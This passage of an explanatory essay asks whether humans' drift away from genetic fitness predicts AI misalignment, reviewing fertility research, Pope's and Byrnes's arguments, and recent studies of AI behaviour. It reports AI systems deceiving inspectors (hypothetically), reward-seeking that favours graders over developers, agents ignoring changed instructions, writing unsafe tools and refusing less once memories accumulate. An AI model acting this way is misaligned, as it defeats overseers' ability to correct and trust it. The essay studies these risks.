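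Children from small families did do better. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, and were much more likely to go to university. The benefit was greatest for children of high-status parents. It lasted into later generations but weakened. The original parents' family size explained 2.0% of the variation in their children's education, 1.1% in their grandchildren's and 0.3% in their great-grandchildren's.

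This success did not bring more descendants. To compare people whose families were at different stages, the researchers estimated each person's long-term fitness:

estimated fitness = sum, over all living descendants, of (relatedness × expected future children)

Relatedness is 1/2 for a child and 1/4 for a grandchild, and it halves with each further generation. A 25-year-old grandson who can expect to have 1.6 children therefore adds 0.4 (1/4 × 1.6) to the total. A 70-year-old daughter adds nothing herself, because she now contributes only through her own descendants.

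This total rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children people had, up to the largest families, whether they came from high-status or low-status homes. If limiting births served fitness, the total should have been highest for people with a moderate number of children. People who grew up in families of seven or more also had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from families of one or two.

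Other modern studies have found similar results over shorter periods. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites research on men in New Mexico that found a nearly linear relationship between numbers of children and grandchildren.

Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare, and found a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did. A tendency to avoid having another child when it seemed hard to support could therefore have raised fitness there, but it would have lowered fitness in twentieth-century Sweden, where nearly all children survived.

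The Swedish study covers one group in one prosperous country. Some theorists think small, wealthy families gain their advantage in rare crises, when poorer lines die out, and Sweden had no such crisis during the study period. But Colleran reports that even in models, it has been extremely difficult to find conditions in which late-breeding, low-fertility lines outcompete others. People in the study also chose their family sizes, and those who had many children may have differed in health or other ways that helped their descendants.

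The results are nevertheless strong evidence against the idea that modern small families increase fitness. They fit Kaplan's version of the investment account best, because parents gained successful children, whom they evidently valued. They do not rule out cultural transmission, which also predicts no gain in descendants and could explain why parents came to value schooling so highly.

### How heritable family size is

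If people who have more children pass on whatever led them to do so, selection should already be raising fertility. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. He inferred from this that the heritability of fertility was about 0.4. Collins and Page report that most modern estimates fall between 0.2 and 0.4.

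Similar fertility among relatives does not by itself show that genes are responsible, since parents also pass on religion, money and opinions about children. Twin studies help separate the effects of genes and upbringing because identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both usually grow up together. In low-fertility populations, these studies have generally found that genes explain more of the variation in fertility than shared upbringing does.

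The heritability of fertility among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910 rose from close to zero before the fall in births to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. Collins and Page explain why this could happen. Selection tends to remove genetic variation that affects fertility in an old environment, but other genetic differences can start to affect fertility in a new one. Once couples have contraception, for example, family size depends more on how much they want children.

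The relevant genes could make people more fertile, more attractive to partners or worse at remembering to use contraceptives, without affecting how much they want children. But one American study found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size, so the wish itself probably has some genetic variation that selection can act on.

Direct comparisons of parents and children suggest a weaker link. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that early research on the British upper classes found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between mothers' and daughters' fertility. Even a correlation of 0.21 leaves more than 95% of the variation unexplained. Most later studies in rich countries found that the link grew stronger or stayed stable. In France, however, *Is the Family Size of Parents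 and Children Still Related?* finds that the link halved between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s, after allowing for social and economic differences.

### Will fertility recover?

Collins and Page put heritability into the UN's population model, using a form of the breeder's equation:

change in average family size per generation = h² × (family size of the average child − family size of the average woman)

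The average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women average two. But three of the four children come from the family of three, so the average child's family has 2.5 children. The difference equals the variance in family size divided by the mean. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the difference is always one child. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility then rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years.

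Including heritability has a large effect on projections for the end of the century. Europe's fertility rate reaches 2.46, compared with 1.83 in the UN's model, which leaves heritability out. The world's rate is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and the population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

This would be very fast evolution. When the average is 1.6 children, a Poisson distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.26, so a rise of 0.3 is about 0.24 standard deviations per generation. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, genetic change rarely exceeds even half that rate for more than a few generations. Selection can act this strongly because the trait is the number of children itself, while a sweet tooth affects that number only slightly. If the estimate is right, premise 3 (that selection is too slow to readjust human drives) is much weaker for the wish to have children than for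 appetites in general.

The main uncertainty is how culture will change in the meantime. Hanson points out in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that Collins and Page assume fertility would otherwise soon stop falling, at close to replacement. So far it has kept falling, and the world rate is already about where they projected it would be in 2100. The EU's rate has fallen by 0.23, from a 20-year high of 1.57 to a low of 1.34, which is enough to cancel 23 years of the predicted rise. Births might have fallen further without selection, but cultural change has been at least as fast.

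Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled both processes. People in their model inherit preferences from their parents and learn ways of life from others. At the start, Colleran explains, 80% have a hidden preference for small families but have large ones because nobody around them lives differently. Once someone does, the new way of life spreads quickly among those who prefer it, and fertility falls. People who prefer large families then have more children, who inherit that preference, until people with this preference dominate the population and fertility recovers. According to *Research trio suggest intergenerational fertility correlations could reverse low birthrates* (2014), this takes several generations.

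In a second version, new ways of life keep appearing and children's preferences can differ from their parents', so low fertility can last. A family line that resisted the appeal of a career, for example, might not resist a later alternative to having children. Kolk and colleagues therefore disagree with Collins and Page less than their opposite predictions suggest. The outcome depends on whether culture keeps producing new reasons to have few children faster than selection produces people who resist them.

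Collins and Page acknowledge that future influences, such as new medical technologies and very attractive virtual reality, could also lower fertility. They argue that fertility could still recover if each new influence has a smaller effect than the last. A growing share of people will descend from those who kept having children despite contraception, low child mortality and paid work for women. A new influence would have to work differently to lower the fertility of these descendants.

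A few groups like the Amish cannot guarantee a recovery either. A community whose couples each raise four children to adulthood will still shrink if more than half of those children leave and have small families like their neighbours.

Changes in who the parents are can also speed up a fall in fertility. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition* examined mothers and daughters in 40 developing countries over the second half of the twentieth century. The results fit a theory in which these changes first speed up the fall in average fertility and later slow it. Selection for larger families may therefore become noticeable only late in a country's transition.

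### Have humans diverged from fitness at all?

Some writers on AI deny that small families show any failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes. Because humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one, Cannell considers the evolution of human intelligence an enormous success. Cannell would count it as a failure if a species became too intelligent to reproduce and died out, but knows of no ruins left by such a species. Cannell also argues that some people plainly want to continue their family line, and that the genes behind this wish would spread if other people stopped having children.

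In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, Katja Grace uses a broader measure. She accepts that people who cared only about spreading their genes would use modern wealth to raise fifty children. But she defines natural selection as a force that favours whatever tends to keep existing, including genes, ideas and rocks. She thinks humanity, or some important part of it, has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies.

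In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares agrees that many people want children and love them deeply, but argues that this is different from wanting genetic fitness. He imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept at once. Soares also expects that parents would still love their children if the children replaced their biology with silicon. Byrnes similarly notes that men do not bid their life savings to become sperm donors.

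| Measure of success | Who uses it | How humans do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies of human genes | Cannell | Extremely well so far |
| How long humanity, or something important about it, lasts | Grace | Possibly very well, but most of the evidence lies in the future |
| Whether people aim at genetic fitness | Soares | Badly, with few exceptions |
| Share of the next generation's genes, given the available opportunities | Critics of Cannell | Badly in rich countries |

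Cannell's critics object that selection does not favour large totals. The commenter TekhneMakre imagines a gene whose carriers have slightly more children than other people, while each copy slightly lowers everyone's fertility. The gene spreads even if it drives the species to extinction. Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups, which can limit the spread of such genes. But the critics' measure, relative reproduction, is closer to fitness as biologists define it and as the four-step argument uses it.

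Relative fitness cannot fall for everyone at once, so the claim must be that individuals could have contributed a larger share of the next generation but did not. The Swedish study comes closest to measuring this. It found that people with more children went on to have more descendants, with no sign of a limit.

Cannell's measure also responds very slowly to behaviour. If world fertility stayed at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before, and a population of 10 billion would take about 27 generations, or nearly 800 years, to shrink to a million. For most of that time humans would still outnumber the other great apes, even though nearly everyone was having fewer children than they could.

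The measures also suit different worries about AI. Cannell's comparison is with human extinction, so he asks only whether the outcome was a disaster. Soares wants to know whether a powerful system will pursue what its training selected for. Human survival is weak evidence on this question because, as a commenter on Grace's essay points out, almost any goal gives people a reason to survive and expand. Large families are a harder test, since raising many children gets in the way of most other things people want.

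## Whether AI training has the structure that produced the human gap

We can draw a warning about AI from human history only if AI development shares the features that led people away from fitness. Pope argues that it does not. Some critics dispute Pope's account of how human abilities grew so quickly, and others dispute what follows from it. Byrnes accepts much of Pope's argument but offers a different comparison that doesn't involve evolution.

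### Two levels of learning

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* starts with an ordinary animal species. The animals' brains make billions of small adjustments over their lives, so one fox learns where the rabbits are and another learns to avoid a farmer's dog. When the foxes die, this knowledge is lost. Natural selection slightly changes the species' mix of genes, and the next generation starts learning again from almost nothing.

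Selection is the outer process here, and learning in each brain is the inner one. Learning is far faster, but only selection leaves lasting results.

Humans go through the same stages, except that they pass on some of what they have learned before they die. In machine-learning terms, each generation gives the next one better training data. This let the results of the fast process accumulate, and Pope's estimate of a 100,000-fold difference in speed comes from that accumulation. The gain was so large because so much learning had previously been lost when individuals died, and it did not require a sudden improvement in brains.

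A developer who copied evolution would train millions of small models from random weights, delete them all, use their scores to adjust the starting design slightly, and begin again. This would waste almost all the computing power. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run, where each update to the weights builds on the previous ones. Pope concludes that AI already has the advantage that culture gave humans, so we shouldn't expect a comparable jump. Larger models and better algorithms should bring steadier gains, much as larger brains did before culture.

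Developers often start a new model from random weights, which looks like the loss of a person's knowledge at death. Pope replies that reusing earlier training would save little computation, because each leading model takes much more than the last. If each takes ten times as much, all the earlier models together took about 11% as much as the newest one.

Pope's claim that evolution's use of resources is shockingly inefficient needs a qualification. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a way for a population to learn about its environment, and tests its theory on the bacterium *E. coli*. It finds that, in complex environments, selection gains information more efficiently than comparable processes. The waste in Pope's account therefore lies in the loss of what brains had learned, and selection itself may have made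 good use of the genes available. The study did not compare selection with brains, so it does not test Pope's further assumption that one update in a brain accumulates more information than one round of selection.

### Three conditions for repeating the human case

To get a sharp left turn for the same reasons as humans did, according to Pope, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build a second learning process inside the first, with an objective that leaves out what the developer wants. The brain is such a process. It learns from prediction errors and from rewards such as food, and neither refers to genetic fitness.
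2. Give the inner process billions of times more optimisation than the outer one.
3. Let the inner process run without supervision, limits or intervention. Evolution does not step in when someone learns to prefer a career to children.

Pope compares this to a carmaker whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers should still design their fuel tanks carefully, but the exploding hubcaps are no evidence about fuel tanks.

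The second condition seems particularly unlikely to arise in ordinary training. Researchers have built two-level systems, and one of them, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all the inner computation. A developer worried about accidentally creating a brain-like inner process could look for a part of the system that updates about a billion times as often as the main training process.

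The third condition is easier to meet than the second, because it depends on how people use a system as well as how they train it. A model that kept learning during deployment, with nobody checking the results, would meet it.

Pope also thinks AI could still advance very quickly by other routes. AI systems might speed up AI research, or they might collect their own training data, for example by running biology experiments. Pope considers the second route riskier because a system that chooses what it learns from could gradually move away from human values. The second route also resembles culture more closely. But neither route would suddenly make use of a vast amount of previously wasted learning, and developers can already experiment with both.

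### How well we understand the rise of culture

Pope's conclusion depends on knowing why human progress sped up so sharply, and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied in 2023 that nobody knows this well enough. Passing on what an animal has learned is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved. Young animals imitate their parents, pick up helpful microbes from them and inherit structures such as beaver dams. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same. Kulveit takes these neurons as a sign that monkeys could learn a great deal by imitation. If so, it is odd that such a large benefit went unused until humans evolved.

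Pope answered that these channels were already full. Suppose selection adds one unit of useful information per generation, and parents can pass on at most 50 units of learning. After 1,000 generations, the species has 1,050 units instead of 1,000. Its young get a head start, but the species advances no faster. If each generation could instead add 50 units to a lasting store, the total would be 51,000. On this view, only humans had a store that kept growing.

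Kulveit doubts that the channels were full. Animals may have passed on less than they could because passing on more was not worth it. Something else, such as language, might then explain the human case. Apes can learn some signs from human teachers, so a wild group that acquired a simple language might benefit greatly without any change in their brains. Kulveit compares this to connecting a modem to an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry far more information.

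If human progress sped up because people began to retain an enormous amount of learning that had previously been wasted, and AI has no comparable waste to recover, then a similar jump in AI is unlikely. If it sped up because humans found a small innovation that made their existing brains more useful, AI systems might find one too.

Pope replied that wasted learning only had to be one of several necessary conditions. In Pope's view, however important language was, it could not have had such a large effect if brains had not already been learning so much faster than genes. Kulveit objected that this makes the theory vaguer, since almost anything could count as an unused resource, including something in AI. For example, if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, the leading model at the time, nothing from the explanation would carry over to the next conversation.

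Kulveit's objection is a good reason to be less certain than Pope, but it does not show that AI will have a sharp left turn. Kulveit is also sceptical of strong conclusions drawn from human evolution, including predictions of sudden jumps.

### Whether an explained event is still evidence

Even if Pope is right about the history, we might still learn something about AI from the human case. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if we ignored every event whose mechanism was slightly different, we would have to discard most historical comparisons. If a leading carmaker really had fitted landmines as hubcaps, we would have learned something about how far to trust companies to avoid obvious dangers.

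Mowshowitz also imagined a different history, in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. If that history would have been reassuring about AI, the one we actually had should be at least a little worrying.

Pope's reply relies on the usual rule for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the human case if sharp left turns are a general tendency / chance of the human case if they are not)

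Suppose we initially give a general tendency a 50% chance of existing, and assume it would have made the human case certain. If the human case had only a 10% chance without the tendency, observing it raises the tendency's probability to about 91%. If the human case had a 95% chance without the tendency, the probability rises only to about 51%. Pope thinks evolution's two-level structure made the human case almost inevitable, so it is hardly evidence for a general tendency. For the same reason, Pope considers Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible.

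Mowshowitz later agreed that if the outcome was inevitable, we should discuss the mechanisms that made it so instead of citing evolution. This seems right. Someone can discover a mechanism they had not considered by looking at the human case, but once they understand it, they have to check whether AI has it too.

Mowshowitz raised a separate objection to the three conditions, pointing out that a dangerous inner process only has to outpace whatever is supposed to control it. It need not be deliberate or billions of times faster. Pope answered that the conditions cover only failures with the same mechanism as the human one. This limits how reassuring the argument can be, because AI could become misaligned in ways that do not meet the conditions.

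### Why abilities might outlast good values

Yudkowsky and Soares describe one of these ways, and it doesn't depend on two levels of learning. In a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky writes that when you have a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but that values aren't corrected in this way.

If an AI that designs bridges is wrong about the strength of steel, its bridges fail in simulations and training corrects the mistake. But if it understands steel and cares about passing inspections rather than about safety, training has nothing to correct in its behaviour as long as the safe designs are also the ones that pass. The difference appears only when the AI finds a way to get an unsafe bridge through inspection, and its knowledge of steel then helps it deceive the inspector.

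Yudkowsky and Soares return to evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sweet food but provides almost none of the energy that made the taste useful. Better knowledge of chemistry helped people satisfy the taste but didn't make them want the energy.

Optimists such as Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge reply that values can apply more widely than abilities. In Byrnes's summary of their case, it is generally easier to know what you want than how to get it. For example, most people firmly oppose making a super-plague even though they don't know how to make one. An AI that learned human preferences could likewise reject plans that it could not yet carry out, and it could ask a person when it was unsure.

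Developers can supply some of the correction that reality doesn't. They can reward the safe bridge over one that merely passes, if they can tell the two apart. A commenter on Byrnes's review adds that AI models learn about human values from enormous amounts of text, including court cases, philosophy and everyday stories, while genes supply only a few crude drives.

But an AI could understand a value without acting on it. It could know exactly what people mean by a safe bridge and still aim only to pass inspections. The optimists' argument works if training makes a system robustly aim for what people want, and the disagreement is largely about whether it does.

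### Selection inside a training run

Researchers have begun to measure which traits training makes more common, partly with tools from evolutionary biology. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation that George Price devised in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it is

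change in average trait = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattering answers earn 0.6 points on average while other answers earn 0.5. If each answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the flattering share rises to about 23% after one round and passes half after eight. Flattery can spread this way even if the developers never intended to reward it, because it tends to accompany what they did reward.

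If no answer is flattering, the covariance is zero and flattery cannot spread. Natural selection has the same limit, since it can favour only variants that already exist. A trait the model never displays during training could therefore remain unaffected by it, then appear later in circumstances that training did not include.

Training does not follow the mathematics of selection exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a simplified model that chooses among several fixed strategies. A number for each strategy determines how often the model uses it, and ordinary gradient training changes this number at the rate

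share of use × (reward of this strategy − average reward)

A strategy that the model uses 1% of the time therefore gains a fiftieth as fast as an equally successful one that it uses half the time. In the standard equation for natural selection, this rate doesn't depend on how often a strategy is used, so both would gain equally fast. It is harder for a rare strategy, good or bad, to become established under this form of training than under natural selection.

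Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general method called Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning as measurable quantities. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the method on several models and training setups. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

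*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. A habit such as checking code for missing brackets helps only with programming, while working out what the grader rewards can help with any task. As tasks become more varied, training reinforces the general strategy more often than any particular habit. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, if training is varied enough.

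The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used artificial documents to teach each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication, found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model. It was a project for a training course and covered one family of models, so it shows at most that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

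Reward-seeking would be an important difference from the human case. Unlike our ancestors, who had no concept of genetic fitness, language models have read about graders and rewards, so training can favour models that aim for a high score. Such a model could keep pursuing the score in new conditions, as a person who explicitly wanted genetic fitness would keep trying to have descendants. It would be misaligned whenever the score differed from what its developers wanted. Faster training updates would not help, because the updates themselves would have reinforced the reward-seeking.

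Natural selection acts on genes, but it is unclear what training selects. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing a model by its cognitive patterns, the internal computations that influence its actions, such as one that makes a robot grab any rubbish it sees. Training can increase or decrease a pattern's influence. But different patterns can produce the same behaviour, so an increase in honest answers does not show whether a model has come to value honesty or has learned that its grader checks for it.

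### The story of Ev

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes compares a training run to a person's lifetime rather than to the history of the species. In his analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that developers write, which specifies how the system learns and what counts as a reward. Evolution corresponds at most to an automatic search for good settings in that code.

Byrnes replaces evolution with an imagined designer called Ev, a minor goddess who created humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tested small groups in Africa as it was then, made some adjustments, and was satisfied. Then she left them alone and came back in 2025.

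| In the story | In AI |
|---|---|
| Ev | Developers |
| The drives and learning ability she designed | Training code, including rewards |
| A human lifetime of learning | Training |
| Adults, who keep learning | Trained systems that keep learning |
| 100,000 years without supervision | Systems working without people understanding and approving what they do |

Ev finds people eating ice cream, exploring video game worlds and arguing about astrology. Some take drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them, and others use contraceptives to avoid the pregnancies she intended. The drives she gave them still work, and in her test groups they produced roughly the behaviour she wanted. But people have created options she did not foresee, and nothing in her design made them want fitness itself.

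Other species could surprise Ev too, but usually because something outside them had changed, such as the climate, whereas humans changed their own surroundings and still do. Byrnes expects Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years. This answers Pope's claim that the human jump was a one-off release of wasted learning. Even if the first jump was, people have kept producing new knowledge and options since.

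Byrnes's story differs from real human history in one way that matters for the speed gap. Real selection kept readjusting people throughout those 100,000 years, although too slowly to keep up with the last two centuries. In the story, Ev readjusts nothing during that time, so the correction interval is 100,000 years, and the trouble comes from her absence rather than from slow correction.

Developers can test an AI system before release, examine its internal workings, check samples of its work and intervene while it is running. Of these, Ev did only the testing. Byrnes calls developers' ability to stay involved an important point, and accepts that close supervision would make a considerable difference.

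Byrnes doubts that testing alone can give much confidence. An AI running a company would have to keep learning about new products, competitors and laws, and might have ideas that neither it nor its developers had during testing. People could deal with new ideas as they arise by supervising the AI during use, but only if they can follow what it is doing. Many optimists picture AI as it was when Byrnes wrote, with a person checking each important step. Byrnes expects developers eventually to build systems that make discoveries without that help, and such systems would be much closer to Ev's humans.

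### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

In Byrnes's account, Ev's humans were so surprising because they combined three abilities. People generate new ideas and share them. They select the better ones, often because they can tell that an idea is true or useful. And they accumulate the results, so each discovery becomes a starting point for the next. Evolution does the same with genes, but much more slowly.

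Byrnes argues that Pope deals mainly with the first of these. Pope reasons that humans pass on far more information than other animals do, and that AI models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, so no sudden change is coming. But a system that absorbs and repeats ideas without judging them may fill up with nonsense, while one that can also discard its mistakes and build on its successes could go far beyond what people taught it.

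People can judge an idea by testing it against the world, as evolution does with every new variant, or by considering whether it makes sense and fits with what is already known. Mathematicians judged proofs the second way for centuries, without computers to check them. Byrnes thinks this second kind of judgement matters so much that the number of experiments an AI runs would be a poor guide to how much it could discover. Two scientists with the same data often learn very different amounts from it.

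As far as Byrnes knew when writing the review, AI had not independently proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. The review's premise was that publicly available models did not yet combine the three abilities to any significant degree. They could criticise an idea within a conversation but could not correct their lasting knowledge as a person does after finding a mistake.

This premise is now out of date for mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for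 years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. AI can therefore produce important ideas that it did not find in human work.

Selection is easier in mathematics than in almost any other field. A program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can try many ideas and find out for certain which proofs are valid. Byrnes had already noted that this would let AI keep improving at mathematics, and that moral philosophy, military strategy and running a business have no equivalent. But Lean cannot determine which unfinished approaches are worth pursuing. Proofs of famous conjectures are too long to find by trying steps at random, so the systems that found them must have had some ability to judge that themselves.

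AI has also begun to accumulate mathematical results. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the company Axiom Math, describes how dozens of AI agents produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. Each checked result can support later ones, much as a textbook lets students start from what earlier mathematicians proved. However, Axiom Math's staff directed the agents, and the theorem was already known.

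These results make Byrnes's scenario more plausible, but they hardly test its most worrying part. Ev's humans surprised her because their discoveries gave them new ways to satisfy old drives. A proof about finite groups gives an AI system few new ways to act on whatever motives it has, but discoveries in biology, persuasion or computer security could give it many.

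## Changes in an AI system after training

Ev's humans surprised her because they kept learning after she had finished testing them. Current AI models mostly do not, at least in their weights, which typically stay fixed after deployment (Chen, Feng and colleagues, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, 2026). But companies increasingly use a model as part of an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps. An agent also includes instructions, tools and often a memory, all of which can change from day to day.

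A system's behaviour can change in deployment in four main ways, listed here from the least to the most lasting:

| What changes | How long it lasts | Whether people can read it | How people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the current context | Until the task or conversation ends | Yes | Start a new conversation |
| Tools the system can use | Until someone removes them | Usually, as program code | Remove the tool, though its effects may remain |
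| Memory files | Until someone deletes or rewrites them | Yes, if the system stores them as text | Delete the entry, though later notes may rely on it |
| Weights | Until further training changes them | Not reliably | Restore an earlier copy or train again |

Many products already have persistent memory. *DriftGuard* (2026) calls it a standard component of production-grade agents, and *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw among the agents that keep lasting memories of their users. These products can learn in deployment by storing notes. Weight updates in deployment are still uncommon, partly because many agent builders can reach the model only through another company's servers.

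### Text in the current context

A model's context is the text it can use to produce its next output. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any results from tools. A model with fixed weights can behave quite differently at the end of a long task than at the start, because its context then contains much more text.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents would keep to an assigned goal under pressure. Four models each managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market, with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles arguing for the other goal, none of which instructed them to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal, compared with when there was no pressure. If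 pressure reduced this share from 80% to 60%, for example, the score was 0.2.

Agents with a simply worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift fell sharply when agents had instructions to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore everything else.

A second test measured whether agents would keep pursuing a temporary goal after they were supposed to drop it. They had to make profits first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch to the emissions goal. They did worse at switching when the first phase lasted longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. The agents were more likely to keep high-emission stocks they already owned than to buy new ones.

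This looks a little like people valuing status long after it has stopped leading to more children, but the cause may be simpler, as the agents seem to have copied the pattern of their past behaviour. When the researchers replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

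Newer models drift less on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its record still in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. Several others recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting across the tests.

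Context can also prevent a correction from working. In another of these tests, the researchers changed an agent's instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it answers switched reliably, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Drift within a conversation disappears when a new conversation starts with the original instructions. It therefore matters most in very long tasks, or when an agent saves part of the context for later.

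### New tools

A tool is a program that a model can call, such as a search engine, a payment service or a program that runs code. A new tool gives the system new options without changing its values, so it is the closest parallel to new technology acting on old human drives. For example, training might give an agent a strong tendency to finish tasks despite obstacles. If the agent can only write messages, it might send a colleague several reminders about a missing password. If it can also run code, the same tendency might lead it to break into the account.

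Some agents write their own tools and keep them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files, and the agent could write a tool for it. In the second, the same kind of tool could do damage, for example by unpacking an archive that someone had designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the pairs. In some cases the tool had a security flaw, and in others it was sound but the agent left out a necessary check.

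Agents were also bad at judging the safety of tools from elsewhere. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular public software and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. This rate rose to 69% with an instruction to assess safety first.

Most of these failures look like carelessness or ignorance rather than bad values. But they resemble human mismatch in one respect, because a tool that worked well in the conditions it was made for did harm in others. A person can read a tool's code and delete the tool, but that doesn't restore files it has already overwritten.

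A system's behaviour can also change when software rearranges the steps it follows. Shao and colleagues kept the model the same and used an automatic search to find a better procedure for writing code. The winning procedure produced three answers and combined them into one. It looked harmless, but the system went from refusing 36.3% of requests for harmful code to refusing 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

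### Memory files

An agent with memory writes notes during or after a task, and software adds some of them to its context in later tasks. Text that would otherwise have disappeared at the end of a conversation can then affect the agent's behaviour for months. Chen and colleagues point out that the same information can be harmless in one conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and more dangerous still once the agent turns it into a rule or a tool.

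Dabas and colleagues tested whether personal details in an agent's memory affect unrelated professional tasks. In one of their 105 scenarios, an agent remembers that its user skims novels. When it then has to merge a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one. With memories like this, eight models changed 38% to 83% of the important settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral.

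The researchers had refined these scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures describe bad cases rather than typical ones. When they gave agents memories written for a different task, the effect shrank by 15% in Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% in GPT-5.4, so part of the effect came from words that the memories and the tools happened to share.

Memory software can add to the problem by recording a preference without the setting in which it applied. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss when an agent repeatedly summarises its own notes. For example, "sometimes prefers cheap flights" might become "prefers cheap flights" and later "always book the cheapest".

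Memories of success can be harmful too. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent solve software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that had worked. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in the context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to only 66.9%.

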